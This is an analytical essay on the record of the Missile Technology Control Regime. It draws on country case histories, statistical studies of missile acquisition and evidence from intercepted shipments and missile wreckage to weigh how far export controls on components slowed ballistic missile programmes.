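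Karp, who counts programmes, judges the regime more favourably. He writes that roughly a dozen countries were actively considering an intercontinental missile in the late 1980s. By 2012 he saw four candidates: Iran, North Korea, India and possibly Pakistan. The earlier figure comes from a Pentagon study and includes countries that were only considering a missile, so some may never have been close to building one. Karp also says that hopeless technical prospects were not the reason Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan and Ukraine quit. He credits the regime with making long-range missiles less respectable and giving governments a reason to cooperate, which are effects of its diplomacy more than of its controls on parts.

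Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, lists nine successes, including the Condor II and Libya, and finds that only ten states in 2018 had both Category I missiles and nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. He worries much less about powerful missiles in countries without such weapons. This standard makes the regime look good, because a state that gives up its nuclear weapons no longer counts as a problem even if it keeps its missiles, and nuclear diplomacy deserves most of the credit for that. Spector acknowledges that outside events helped in nearly all his cases, but argues that the regime gave diplomats an agreed standard to press for when a new leader or the end of the Cold War created an opening.

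One of Spector's nine successes is doubtful. He counts China's 1992 decision not to send M-9 and M-11 missiles to Pakistan, but Karp says China supplied M-11s to Pakistan in 1992–93.

Sidhu's 2007 review, Arms Control Today's *Looking Back*, is the most critical. He thinks the regime did reasonably well at getting Western governments to agree on what not to sell, but he calls its achievements in limiting the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "minimal at best and dubious at worst". He notes that the missile suppliers Iraq declared to the United Nations in 2002 included nine American companies, seven British ones and one French one, but he does not say how many of those sales came after 1987. Unlike Karp, he counts it against the regime that Taiwan and South Korea moved on to cruise missiles after dropping their ballistic ones.

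### Brazil kept its launcher

Brazil had one of the strongest rocket industries in the developing world. It started building research rockets, the Sonda series, in the 1960s with American help. In 1979 it approved a plan for its own satellites, a launch site near the equator, and a launcher called the VLS that would put 200 kg into low orbit. In the mid-1980s two companies, Orbita and Avibras, began turning the same technology into weapons. *Brazil's Accession to the MTCR* (Bowen, 1996) lists eight missiles reportedly under development, with ranges from 150 to 1,000 km.

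Brazil lacked inertial guidance. Bowen cites a 1992 Pentagon study that found the VLS programme particularly weak in "inertial navigation and vehicle control systems". According to Flight International, the United States refused to sell Brazil a complete guidance platform. It also persuaded France to block the transfer of the Viking rocket engine, which Arianespace had offered in order to win a contract to launch two Brazilian satellites.

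The launcher's manager, Colonel Thiago Ribeiro, told a Brazilian newspaper that his team had turned to the black market. According to Furniss, he said Brazil had bought guidance parts and software separately from Russia, France, Italy, Germany and even the United States, and had now "mastered the guidance technology". Bowen doubted in 1996 that it had, because guidance still seemed to be delaying the first launch.

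Bowen says the embargo had brought the VLS to a virtual standstill. The magazine likewise blames the regime for most of the delay, counting from a planned first flight in 1985. But the regime began two years after that date, and according to FAS's *Brazil*, the first flight had already slipped to 1989 by November 1984. The VLS first flew in November 1997, so the controls can explain at most eight of the twelve years of delay. That flight failed because one of the boosters did not ignite. A second flight failed in 1999, and in 2003 a third rocket exploded on the ground and killed 21 people. By then Brazil had been a member of the regime for years and could buy guidance systems legally. This removed a real bottleneck, but Brazil still had no working launcher.

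Brazil's military missile programmes ended for other reasons as well. They were partly a business, which collapsed. Iraq had taken about 40 per cent of Brazil's arms exports in the late 1980s, and it came under UN sanctions in August 1990. Orbita closed in 1991. Bowen also points to the change from military to civilian rule, the end of Argentina's Condor II and Brazil's hope of a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

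Brazil joined the regime in October 1995. It had to end Avibras's longer-range missile work, but it kept its VLS space launcher and could now buy parts for it from other members. The United States had made this possible in 1993 by dropping its demand that new members give up their space launchers. It also waived sanctions over a Russian transfer of missile technology to Brazil. Critics thought the launcher could become cover for an intercontinental missile, but this has not happened. Karp defends such deals as the way the regime grew. Avibras still works on shorter-range missiles. Inter-American Dialogue's *Brazilian Defense Industry* (2026) reports that the company is starting work on a new tactical missile that will fly a high ballistic arc.

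### South Africa ran out of reasons

South Africa began with much less than Brazil. In the 1970s it had little or no experience with large engines, propellant production or inertial guidance, according to NTI's *South Africa Missile Overview*. It was also under a United Nations arms embargo. Despite the embargo, a single supplier, Israel, made up for almost everything South Africa lacked by giving it missile designs and the ability to make the ten-ton solid motors of the Israeli Jericho-2. In July 1989 South Africa fired a rocket that flew 1,450 km.

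The United States then threatened its defence trade with Israel, the supplier, until Israel promised to follow the regime's rules, as Bowen describes. South Africa stopped working with Israel on missiles in 1992. By then, South Africa had much less use for the missiles. It had planned to arm them with nuclear warheads but never made one light enough, and by the early 1990s it had dismantled its bombs and had only a project to launch satellites left.

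In *Ending South Africa's Rocket Program*, Sokolski (1993), who represented the Pentagon at the negotiations, describes how that project ended. The United States imposed missile sanctions in September 1991, and President de Klerk telephoned President Bush within 48 hours to protest. The State Department offered to lift the sanctions if South Africa let inspectors check that its rocket was for peaceful use. Sokolski opposed this because inspectors could not have detected a switch to military use in time to stop it. He argued that the Americans should instead show the South Africans that the launcher would lose money, and the Pentagon had a RAND Corporation study that supported his argument.

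At a dinner in Cape Town, South Africa's foreign minister, Pik Botha, asked what his country would get for giving up the rocket. Sokolski replied that it would free up to a billion dollars and over a thousand trained engineers, which South Africa was wasting on the launcher. The government soon withdrew its subsidy. The project's managers spent a year looking for customers in Europe and found essentially none, while officials at the International Monetary Fund warned that the project could complicate new loans. Botha announced the end of the project on 30 June 1993.

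Sokolski calls this a direct result of American policy, a policy he worked on himself. Even in his account, a shortage of parts played almost no role. South Africa later had to destroy its rocket plants before it could join the regime in September 1995. These terms were much harsher than the ones Brazil got a month later.

### Taiwan and South Korea, held back by an ally

Taiwan and South Korea had good industries, and their dangerous neighbours gave them a motive to build missiles. They also relied on the United States for weapons and protection. Both started their missile work by modifying an American anti-aircraft missile, the Nike Hercules.

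Taiwan's most ambitious missile was the Tien Ma, or Sky Horse, which would have carried 500 kg about 1,000 km. NTI's *Taiwan Missile Overview* describes it as the intended carrier for a nuclear weapon that Taiwan was secretly developing. FAS's *Long-Range Missiles* says that Taiwan apparently abandoned it in 1981, while NTI dates the research to the 1980s. Open Nuclear Network (2021) concludes that the precise reasons it ended "remain unclear". If the 1981 date is right, the regime cannot have been the cause, because it was not formed until 1987.

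The evidence about Taiwan's space launcher is better. In 1989 the government said it should be able to launch a 200-pound satellite within five years. Sokolski says that American officials used the same economic argument there as in South Africa, and Taiwan suspended the project. In 2008 Taiwan's space office again proposed a launcher, a small one of its own. *US qualms may have nixed Taiwan space launch program* (J. Michael Cole, 2011) cites sources who thought American objections had forced Taiwan to drop or delay it.

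It is harder to say which skill Taiwan lacked. Stephen Cole (2001) says in *Strategic Weapons* that guidance was the main problem with a new 1,000 km missile, but his item is very short and has no named source. Taiwan has a ballistic missile with a range of 120 km, according to CSIS's *Tien Chi*, but it could reach the mainland only from Taiwan's outlying islands. Taiwan turned to cruise missiles for longer ranges.

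South Korea tested its first ballistic missile in 1978. The following year it agreed with the United States to limit its missiles' range to 180 km, and in 1991 it promised not to acquire space launchers. By 1993, Sokolski notes, it was already asking to be released from the promise on space launchers. In 2001 the two governments agreed that South Korea could have missiles with a range of up to 300 km and build larger space launchers, and South Korea joined the regime. Membership made it easier to get help, and South Korea's first successful satellite launch, in 2013, used a Russian first stage.

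The United States then loosened the limits on South Korea's missiles as the threat from North Korea grew. It accepted a range of 800 km in 2012, dropped the cap on warhead weight in 2017 and ended the restrictions in 2021. South Korea built bigger missiles after each change. In 2022 it put satellites into orbit on its own rocket, and in 2024 it paraded a ballistic missile that reportedly carries an eight-tonne warhead.

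South Korea is the best evidence in any of the comparisons that outside restraint held a programme back, because it had the motive and the industry to build missiles throughout, and its missiles grew when the limits loosened. But it had promised those limits to the United States, and it kept the promise because it needed American troops and weapons. Few other targets of the regime had that need.

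### Libya could not find a seller

Libya had plenty of money but lacked nearly every technology a missile needs, so it had to buy them abroad. It reportedly offered Brazil a $2 billion arms deal in exchange for help with missiles, and offered to pay for developing one of Orbita's designs. Gaddafi also wanted Argentina's Condor II, but he never got a long-range missile from either country. Libya did have Soviet Scuds, and it bought a few longer-range versions from North Korea.

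In December 2003 Gaddafi agreed to give up his Category I missiles along with his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. He wanted to end Libya's isolation after more than ten years of sanctions, and the United States had just invaded Iraq. Spector notes that Libya did not fully carry out the missile part of the deal until after Gaddafi's fall in 2011.

Libya's experience is better evidence that component controls work than Brazil's or South Africa's. Libya had plenty of cash and kept trying to buy missiles, but it failed because it could not build one itself and the better sellers were leaving the market. Two of those sellers, Argentina and Brazil, left partly because of American pressure and partly because they had run out of money or customers.

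### North Korea: Soviet designs and a Russian customer

The regime's members gradually persuaded most exporters to stop selling whole missiles. Bowen writes that by the early 1990s, North Korea was the only country still willing to export them in violation of the rules. Its exports still did a great deal of damage, because its Nodong missile, with a range of about 1,000 km, became the basis of both Iran's Shahab-3 and Pakistan's Ghauri.

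North Korea's missile programme began before the MTCR existed, with Soviet Scuds acquired through Egypt around 1980. For years outsiders thought North Korea had enlarged the Scud into the Nodong largely by itself. Then in October 2010 it displayed the Musudan, which seems to derive from the R-27, a Soviet submarine-launched missile. Karp cites a later analysis that found the Scuds and Nodongs had also relied on continuing Russian supplies and technology. Russia has been an MTCR member since 1995, and Karp wrote that if the analysis was right, its compliance was "dubious or its law enforcement comical".

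Proven designs would help explain how North Korea managed with so little testing. Graham and Mistry say that it deployed the Nodong after a single flight test, whereas France, Israel and India tested their missiles five to twelve times. Bigger missiles were harder to develop, and Mistry said in an interview for World Politics Review's *Global Insider* that all three flight tests of North Korea's long-range rocket up to then had failed. North Korea then reached orbit in December 2012, tested an intercontinental missile in 2017 and flew one with solid fuel in 2023. Many analysts think the engine of the 2017 missile derives from a Soviet design, the RD-250.

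The usual forms of pressure had little effect on North Korea. The United States sanctioned North Korean trading companies in 1992 and 1996, according to Cupitt's *Export Controls and Missile Technology Transfers*, a 1998 working paper for the same commission as Isby's. North Korea had almost no trade with America to lose, and it needed the income from missile sales. However, Karp reports that the analyst Joshua Pollack found that North Korea's missile exports had fallen sharply since the early 1990s. Pollack thought the main reason was that fewer countries wanted to buy.

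Russia has been North Korea's biggest missile customer since 2023. Russian forces began firing North Korean ballistic missiles at Ukraine at the end of that year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and in June the two countries signed a defence treaty. Eleven governments then set up their own monitoring team. The team reported in May 2025 that North Korea had sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024, and that Russia had returned data on how they performed, which improved their guidance.

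Russia has fired dozens of North Korea's newer missiles in combat and told the makers where they landed. That feedback may help North Korea more than a shipment of parts would. Ukrainian sources told Reuters in February 2025 that the missiles were typically missing by 50 to 100 metres, down from 1 to 3 km. These are wartime claims from one side, but so much feedback would be expected to improve accuracy. The regime's rules cover such data, but the regime cannot force Russia to comply.

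### Pakistan: two suppliers and one enemy

China supplied Pakistan with M-11 missiles and, later, industrial technology, and North Korea supplied it with the Nodong. By 2006 Pakistan had also tested the Shaheen-2, a two-stage missile with a range of 2,000 km.

According to two former American officials quoted by Spector, China pledged in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000 to stop helping other countries' missile programmes, but Chinese firms continued to send missile-related technology to Pakistan, Iran, North Korea, Libya and Syria. China published an export control list close to the regime's in 2002, but the United States continued to sanction Chinese firms. American officials told Spector that China was trying to enforce its rules but could not keep up with the volume of its trade. Cupitt thought that China would also risk losing an important ally if it abandoned Pakistan's missile programme, so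 tougher American sanctions might only have made China less cooperative.

Pakistan's motive for developing missiles was India, and the regime arguably strengthened that motive in 2016 by letting India join while keeping all its missiles. A few months later, Pakistani officials told a visiting delegation from the regime that India's intercontinental missiles and missile defences were endangering the region, according to The Express Tribune's *India's missile programmes 'a threat to regional peace'* (2017).

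The United States has continued to sanction Pakistan's missile programme without stopping it. It sanctioned seven Pakistani entities in 2016 and the state agency that builds the country's long-range missiles in December 2024. That month, a White House official said Pakistan was working towards a missile that could reach the United States. Pakistan says its missiles are only for deterring India. In August 2025, three months after a short conflict with India, it announced a new army command for conventional rockets and missiles.

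### Iran and the argument over imports

Iran's interest in missiles goes back to its war with Iraq in the 1980s, when Iraqi Scuds hit its cities. Sidhu adds that Iran could not reliably buy combat aircraft, so it also needed missiles for some of the missions an air force would fly. Iran bought Scuds from North Korea, then the equipment to make them, then the Nodong missile.

By 2012 experts disagreed about whether Iran still needed foreign suppliers. Karp thought it probably did. He reasoned that if North Korea had relied on Russian parts all along, then Iran, which had copied North Korean missiles, might be less independent than it looked. He also wrote that Chinese-made exhaust vanes were reportedly still reaching Iran in 2010, but the leaked American cable he cites is from November 2007. In 2011 a United Nations panel reported "conflicting views" on whether sanctions were affecting Iran's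 programme.

Uzi Rubin argued that Iran could by then make progress without imports, though imports sped it up. If Karp was right, a really tight embargo would have stopped the programme, whereas Rubin would have expected it only to slow down.

Nobody has managed to impose such an embargo, but later events fit Rubin's view better. After Iran fired large salvos at Israel in April and October 2024, Israeli aircraft destroyed several of its mixers for solid propellant. Israeli sources told the news site Axios that Iran could not make these mixers and had to buy them from China. The strike was a harsher test than any export control, because it removed machines that Iran already had. It probably slowed production, but Iran still had enough missiles to fire more than 500 at Israel in June 2025. Most of those missiles would have been built before the mixers were destroyed, so the war is weak evidence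 of how long Iran could have gone without new mixers.

The United Nations restrictions on Iran's missile trade expired in October 2023 and came back in September 2025. Russia and China, the most important suppliers, both rejected their return.

### Skill, suppliers and motive

The table summarises the eight countries. The entries for skill and motive are rough judgements from the histories above.

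| Country | Industrial skill around 1990 | Main foreign source | Motive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | High, weak in guidance | Western firms, then the black market | Exports and prestige, fading by 1991 | Ended missiles, kept launcher |
| South Africa | Moderate, with Israeli help | Israel, until 1992 | Nuclear deterrence, gone by the early 1990s | Ended both |
| Taiwan | High | United States, some Israeli help | Strong | Dropped long-range ballistic missiles, built cruise missiles |
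| South Korea | High | United States, later Russia for space | Strong | Accepted limits until 2021 |
| Libya | Very low | Soviet Union, North Korea | Ambitious, but tradeable | Gave up in 2003 |
| North Korea | Moderate | Soviet and Russian designs | Very strong | Intercontinental missiles |
| Iran | Low, then rising | North Korea, China | Strong | Large force of medium-range missiles |
| Pakistan | Low, then rising | China, North Korea | Very strong | Nuclear-armed medium-range missiles |

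A country's industrial skill did not predict well how far its missile programme would get. Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea had better industries than Iran or Pakistan, but their programmes achieved less. All three countries that continued their programmes had a strong motive, at least one supplier that ignored the regime, and no American security guarantee to lose. We cannot tell which of these factors mattered most, because there are only eight countries to compare and the factors nearly always occur together.

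The Arms Control Association has pointed out a side effect of reducing the number of suppliers. The few that remain face little competition, and a country that has already paid to develop missiles has more reason to stay outside the regime. Buyers can also become suppliers. The association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* notes that Iran has supplied missile production items to Syria.

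### Did the states that stopped care least?

Comparisons across countries have a selection problem, because the missile programmes that ended under export controls may be the ones that would have ended anyway. Suppose ten countries start missile programmes, five of them half-heartedly, and export controls have no effect. The five half-hearted countries give up at the next budget crisis, and the other five finish their missiles. Someone comparing the ten afterwards would find that controls were in force when each cancelled programme ended, and might count five successes for the controls.

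Brazil and South Africa both seem to have had weak reasons to keep their rockets. Brazil wanted missiles largely to sell them, and South Africa cancelled a launcher that no longer had a military purpose. Spector's list is especially likely to include such cases, because he starts with programmes that stopped and then looks for the regime's part in stopping them. Karp replies that the successes should not be dismissed as easy cases, because every one took concerted effort. Sokolski's account supports him on the effort, but we cannot judge from how hard the Americans worked how much the other country wanted its rocket.

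South Korea is the strongest counterexample, since it clearly wanted longer-range missiles and built them once it could. Taiwan may be another. Both cases suggest that outside pressure can restrain a determined government, at least when the pressure comes from its protector.

Comparing existing programmes can also make the controls look less effective than they were, because it leaves out governments that were put off by the cost and difficulty of getting parts and never started one. Karp recalls a fear in the 1980s that many countries would work their way up from artillery rockets to large missiles. That did not happen, and the controls may be part of the reason, but studies of countries that already had programmes cannot show it. Officials also concentrate on the most determined buyers, so the countries under the tightest controls, such as North Korea, tend to be those where the controls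 have worked least well.

Motive is hard to use as an explanation because it changes, and the controls may themselves change it. Mistry thinks the regime can temporarily reduce a government's determination to build missiles. If so, a country that seems to have had little interest in missiles may have lost interest because the controls made them harder to build. Interest can also return. Delory and Maitre (2025), in *The Growing Appeal of Missiles*, find new interest in ballistic missiles in the Middle East, Asia and Europe, much of it from governments that want accurate conventional weapons and have no plans for nuclear ones. To separate the effect of controls from that of motive, a study would have to measure motive before the outcome was known and include the countries that never tried to build missiles.

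## Statistical studies of missile acquisition

Statistical studies include the countries that never tried to build a missile, which the case comparisons mostly leave out. They use the same few measures for every country and test which measures are associated with acquiring missiles. Few scholars have done this. *Ballistic Missiles and International Conflict*, a study of whether missiles make crises more likely, reported "almost no theoretical or empirical scholarship" on the subject.

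### Armed neighbours and the regime's norms

In *Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, Barkley (2008) studied 119 countries from 1967 to 1997 and found that a country was more likely to get ballistic missiles the more of its neighbours had them, though the relationship was not linear. He thinks governments were responding rationally to a threat by acquiring a deterrent. The study of crises gives this some support. Among pairs of countries between 1946 and 2007, those with missiles were less likely to face a challenge but more likely to start a crisis themselves, which gives their neighbours good reason to worry.

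Anti-aircraft missiles also made countries more likely to get ballistic missiles. Ballistic missiles are more useful when a rival's air defences can stop bombers but not ballistic missiles. They are also less risky to fire when a country's own air defences make it harder for the rival to hit back.

Barkley found that international norms arising from the MTCR lowered the chance of acquisition, but not enough to offset the effect of armed neighbours. The study estimated the effect of these norms, not the effect of refusing to sell gyroscopes or propellant mixers. Its data cover 31 years and end in 1997, and the regime existed for only the last 11 of those years. Mistry's case comparison found that the regime did fairly well in its first decade and badly afterwards, so a study that ran ten years longer might have found a weaker effect.

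### Who built long-range missiles

The most detailed figures come from Oliveira's *Os que querem, os que podem e os que têm* (2018), a Brazilian doctoral thesis whose title means "Those who want, those who can and those who have". It covers only countries that made their own ballistic missiles with a range over 1,000 km, so it excludes Saudi Arabia, which bought its missiles from China. Oliveira lists eleven such countries: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa, North Korea, Pakistan and Iran.

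Many studies treat each country in each year as a separate observation, so 119 countries over 31 years give up to 3,689 observations. Oliveira objects that statistical tests on so many observations can detect effects too small to matter. She instead compares nearly 200 countries, counting each one once. The last column of the table gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the condition made no difference.

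| Condition, before any missile was built | Builders among countries that met it | Builders among the rest | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a military rival | 11 of 135 (8%) | 0 of 62 | 2% |
| Had a nuclear-armed rival | 9 of 49 (18%) | 2 of 148 (1%) | Under 0.01% |
| Had any civil space agreement | 7 of 53 (13%) | 4 of 144 (3%) | 1% |
| Had an agreement on launch technology, or belonged to Europe's joint space agencies | 1 of 20 (5%) | 10 of 177 (6%) | 100% |
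| Belonged to the MTCR | 0 of 30 | 12 of 168 (7%) | 22% |

The thesis has some small inconsistencies. The last row has twelve builders instead of eleven, for example.

Every country that built long-range missiles had a rival, but 124 other countries had rivals and never built one. Having a rival therefore seems close to necessary but far from sufficient. Money also helped, and among the richest quarter of countries, 35 per cent of those with a nuclear-armed rival built long-range missiles.

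Oliveira concludes that demand matters far more than access to technology. To test this, she collected nearly 400 civil space agreements, searching hardest for those involving countries that had missiles so that gaps in her data would not favour her hypothesis. Countries with any space agreement did build missiles more often, but the difference disappeared when she counted only cooperation on launch technology, the kind most useful for missiles. Among the richest quarter of countries, those with such cooperation were less likely to build missiles. She doubts that the cooperation prevented them from doing so, and suggests that suppliers may prefer to help countries that promise peaceful use.

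This is weak evidence about controls on parts, because her count leaves out agreements made specifically to develop missiles. It also seems to miss much civil help. France is the only builder with launch cooperation in her data, having joined a European launcher organisation before it had its missiles. India therefore counts as having had no such help, although France had licensed a rocket engine to it and West Germany had taught it guidance. Pakistan and Iran also count as having had none, although both based missiles on North Korea's Nodong. All five countries on her list that built their missiles after 1987 relied on foreign technology in some way.

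The thesis also includes a case study of Canada, which built neither nuclear weapons nor long-range missiles, although it was rich and had nuclear-armed rivals and plenty of scientific cooperation. Oliveira finds that security mattered most, that access to technology mattered little, and that Canada's idea of itself played a part.

### What the membership figures can show

No country in Oliveira's data built a long-range missile after joining the MTCR. This is evidence against the fear that governments would join to get missile parts and then use them for a weapon, but it is much weaker evidence that the regime stopped any country from building a missile.

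Six of Oliveira's eleven builders had their missiles before the MTCR was founded in 1987. The United States, Britain and France therefore count as builders outside the MTCR, although they helped to found it. Excluding those six leaves five builders among about 192 countries. If membership made no difference, there would be about a 42 per cent chance that none of the five was among the 30 members. The same calculation for her original figures gives 13 per cent. The comparison looks stronger when Oliveira drops the poorer half of countries, which leaves no builders among 29 members and ten among 72 others, but those ten still include the six early builders.

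The dates are also uncertain. Oliveira took most of them from Barkley's data and found that other sources disagreed about Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Israel's missile dates from either 1980 or 1989, so it could have come before or after the regime's founding. With so few cases, changing one country's date can noticeably change the result.

Oliveira also leaves out alliances because she could not find a good way to code them in a single comparison. This is a serious omission, since South Korea accepted limits on its missiles for decades because it depended on the United States. She notes that statistical studies of nuclear weapons have reached different conclusions about whether having a nuclear-armed ally makes a country less likely to build a bomb. In her view, the conclusions drawn from such data can reverse depending on the model used.

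### Numbers of missiles and their quality

*The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Knox, 2017), an undergraduate research paper from the University of Pennsylvania, lists every ballistic missile that countries held in May 2017 and traces how missiles spread in each region. Knox concluded that the regime had slowed their spread and limited new missile powers to fairly basic types. He also thought the regime suffered from the absence of Middle Eastern members, from transfers that helped buyers start their own production, and from members that undermined the rules.

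We would expect missiles to spread more slowly if the regime worked, but their spread could also slow without controls. Once most of the governments that badly want missiles have them, fewer new buyers are left. Newcomers also tend to start with simple missiles, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

Counting the states that hold missiles also mixes sales the regime tries to prevent with sales it allows. About 30 states hold ballistic missiles, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Current trends in ballistic missile proliferation*. Some of them bought short-range missiles from the United States, which the consortium describes as the main supplier under the regime.

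*Climbing the Ladder* (Early, Fahrenkopf and colleagues, 2022) studied missile quality directly, but for cruise missiles. It covers every land-attack cruise missile that national militaries deployed between 1991 and 2015. Countries with these missiles may differ from the rest in ways that also affect quality, so the paper uses a two-step model that first estimates which countries have them at all, and then what makes some arsenals more advanced than others. More advanced missiles were associated with insecurity, experience with related technologies, very democratic or very authoritarian government, and MTCR membership.

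The membership result has at least three possible explanations. Members may find it easier to buy advanced parts from one another. The regime may be holding back countries outside it, which would leave members ahead even if membership brought them no benefits. Or countries that already had advanced arms industries may have been more likely to join. The founders included the United States, Britain and France, so the last explanation must account for at least some of the difference. The two-step model corrects for which countries have cruise missiles, but not for which countries join the regime.

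Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the cruise missile study and advised Knox, thinks the regime has made a real difference. He argues that long-range engines and guidance systems are hard to build and that nearly all the advanced producers are members (Horowitz 2017). This argument from engineering and market structure is plausible, but the statistics do little to test it.

### How a useless control can look effective

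An invented example shows why these results are hard to read as cause and effect. Suppose that 100 countries have no long-range missile at the start of 1977, and that another 100 have none at the start of 1988. Suppose also that a country facing a serious threat has a one in four chance of building a missile within ten years, that a safe country never builds one, and that export controls have no effect.

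In the first period, 40 countries face a threat. In the second, after the Cold War ends, only 20 do. Forty of the safe countries then join a new export control regime, while the 20 threatened countries all stay out.

| Group | Threatened countries | Safe countries | Missile builders | Share that build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–86, everyone | 40 | 60 | 10 | 10% |
| 1988–97, everyone | 20 | 80 | 5 | 5% |
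| 1988–97, regime members | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| 1988–97, non-members | 20 | 40 | 5 | 8% |

A researcher comparing the periods before and after the regime began would find that missile-building halved, and one comparing members with non-members would find that no member built a missile. Both findings would seem to be good evidence that the policy worked, even though it had no effect.

Researchers could avoid the mistake if they knew exactly which countries faced a threat, because one in four threatened countries builds a missile in both periods. But they have to estimate threats from records of wars and rivalries. More than two-thirds of the world's countries have rivals by Oliveira's broad measure. If a measure misses part of a change in threat, researchers can mistake the effect of that part for an effect of the regime.

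The timing problem in the example occurs in practice, because a variable for "after 1987" combines the regime with other changes from the same period. Karp gives the regime a good deal of credit, but also says that the end of the Cold War and the decline of wars between states played major roles. Supply changed too, since Moscow had stopped handing out Scuds by 1998, when Isby wrote.

That date doesn't mark the start of effective controls either. Argentina's Condor II program lost a German supplier to political pressure before 1987 and kept an Italian one after the regime began. The variable also has the same value for a country that could not buy gyroscopes as for a country that never wanted them, so it cannot measure the effect of controlling gyroscopes.

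Countries also choose whether to apply for membership, and existing members choose whether to admit them. Bowen recounts that the regime grew from seven like-minded governments to 29 in its first decade. From 1993, American policy was that new members should give up their offensive missiles, so a government determined to keep building them had a reason to stay out. Members may therefore show restraint partly because it was a condition of entry.

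### Data that could separate the causes

Researchers could separate the effect of the MTCR's component controls from the effects of norms and alliances by comparing parts on its list with similar unlisted parts. A control targets particular parts, while a new ally or a change in norms affects a whole missile programme and so should affect both kinds of part. Suppose engineers in several countries took four years longer to get a type of gyroscope after the regime listed it. If similar unlisted parts took one year longer to get over the same period, the listing would probably account for about three years of the delay.

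A statistical study of individual parts would need data on when engineers first looked for each part, who refused to sell it, and when the engineers found another supplier or learned to make it. The record for India's cryogenic engine is nearly this complete, but few other parts have one like it. The obvious place to start would be the notices that MTCR members send one another when they deny an export, but these would leave out smuggled parts and orders that buyers never placed because they expected a refusal.

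The effect of norms might be visible among countries that accept the regime's principle but are not members. According to Karp, 134 countries had signed the Hague Code of Conduct by 2012. Signatories to this 2002 agreement pledge not to help ballistic missiles spread, and many of them are not MTCR members. A study could compare countries with similar access to parts but different commitments, but it would have to account for how easy the pledge is to sign for governments that don't want missiles.

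To account for alliances, researchers would need the dates and terms of security guarantees and any limits the protector placed on its ally's missiles. The United States loosened its limits on South Korea's missiles several times after South Korea joined the regime in 2001, so those years can help separate the effect of an ally's limits from the effect of joining.

The United States loosened its drone export policy in 2020 and again in 2025, which offers another possible test. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, tracked which countries sought and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019, and found that security threats such as terrorism were not the only cause. Extending their data could show whether countries that had wanted American drones bought them after the policy changed, and whether they bought fewer from China or Turkey. However, such a study would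 cover sales of complete drones, so it would provide little evidence about controls on parts.

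## What procurement records and recovered parts show

Investigators can sometimes trace a single part from its maker to a missile using customs records, court cases, sanctions notices and missile wreckage. The statistical studies lack this detail. However, this evidence is much better at showing what a programme still buys abroad than what it tried and failed to buy.

### Iraq under inspection

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having missiles with a range of more than 150 km and sent inspectors to enforce the ban. The inspectors could read factory files and question engineers, which export control officials almost never get to do.

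Iraq kept trying to import guidance equipment. In November 1995 Jordan intercepted a shipment of Russian gyroscopes and accelerometers on its way to Baghdad, and the next month UN divers pulled more of them out of the Tigris. The instruments came from dismantled Soviet submarine missiles with intercontinental range and were far better than a 150 km missile needs. Iraq may have wanted them for a longer-range missile, or it may have bought whatever was for sale. Either way, the purchase fits the Pentagon's 1998 survey, which gave Iraq its lowest grade for inertial instruments.

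In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN weapons inspectors, told the Security Council that Iraq had imported 380 rocket engines, propellant chemicals and guidance equipment despite UN sanctions. The illegal imports had continued until December 2002. These sanctions were much stricter than the MTCR, yet many banned goods still got through.

The engines were probably for the al-Samoud 2, a missile whose longest test flight was 183 km. Iraq's lengthened Scuds had flown up to 600 km in 1991. Bombing and inspections explain much of that decline, so the embargo was at most part of the cause. But a country can evidently smuggle in hundreds of engines and still end up with a shorter-range missile than it had before.

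Iraq's own list of suppliers is harder to interpret. Its December 2002 declaration named the 17 American, British and French companies that Sidhu counted, and he notes in Arms Control Today that it also named American government agencies and laboratories. But Iraq did much of its buying in the 1980s, partly before the regime existed, and a supplier could be on the list without having broken any rule. Still, Karp writes that the worst offenders when the regime began were Western European countries willing to supply Iraq with larger booster engines.

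### Parts in the wreckage

Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, has examined hundreds of Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons in Ukraine. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) reports that CAR has recorded well over 12,000 of their parts. Militarnyi's *CAR* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian defence news site, summarises new figures on counterfeits that CAR published in September 2026. The table combines the figures from both sources. The counterfeit figures cover each country's weapons in general.

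| Weapons | Foreign parts | Counterfeit or suspected, among parts CAR traced |
|---|---|---|
| Russian ballistic and cruise missiles | 53% (36% Russian, 11% unknown) | About 20% |
| Shahed 136 drones, an Iranian design | 99% of about 1,400 parts with a known maker | 16% |
| North Korean ballistic missile, January 2024 | All of more than 290 parts | 52% |

Most of the parts recovered from the North Korean missile that hit Kharkiv on 2 January 2024 came from its navigation system. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) traced their markings to 26 companies in the United States, China, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Switzerland and Taiwan, according to Militarnyi's *Significant share of Western components was found in DPRK ballistic missiles*. Euromaidan Press' *North Korean missile fired by Russia in Ukraine contained US, European components* reports that about 75 per cent of the parts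 had links to American companies. UN experts who inspected wreckage in Kharkiv that spring, shortly before their panel closed, also found recent Western parts.

Many of the parts were less than three years old, according to Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024), so North Korea was still buying electronics long after the UN imposed sanctions in 2006. It also used them quickly. *North Korean missiles produced in 2024 used in Ukraine* (2024), also by Conflict Armament Research, reports that one of four missiles Russia fired in July and August 2024 carried a production mark from that year. The organization has found no sign that North Korea makes its own chips for these weapons.

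Brand names overstate how many of the parts come from the West. American companies often have their chips made in other countries, and some chips with American markings are fakes. Across the ten North Korean missiles that CAR had documented by April 2025, 48 per cent of the parts had American brands. If many of those are counterfeit, American companies designed or sold a smaller share.

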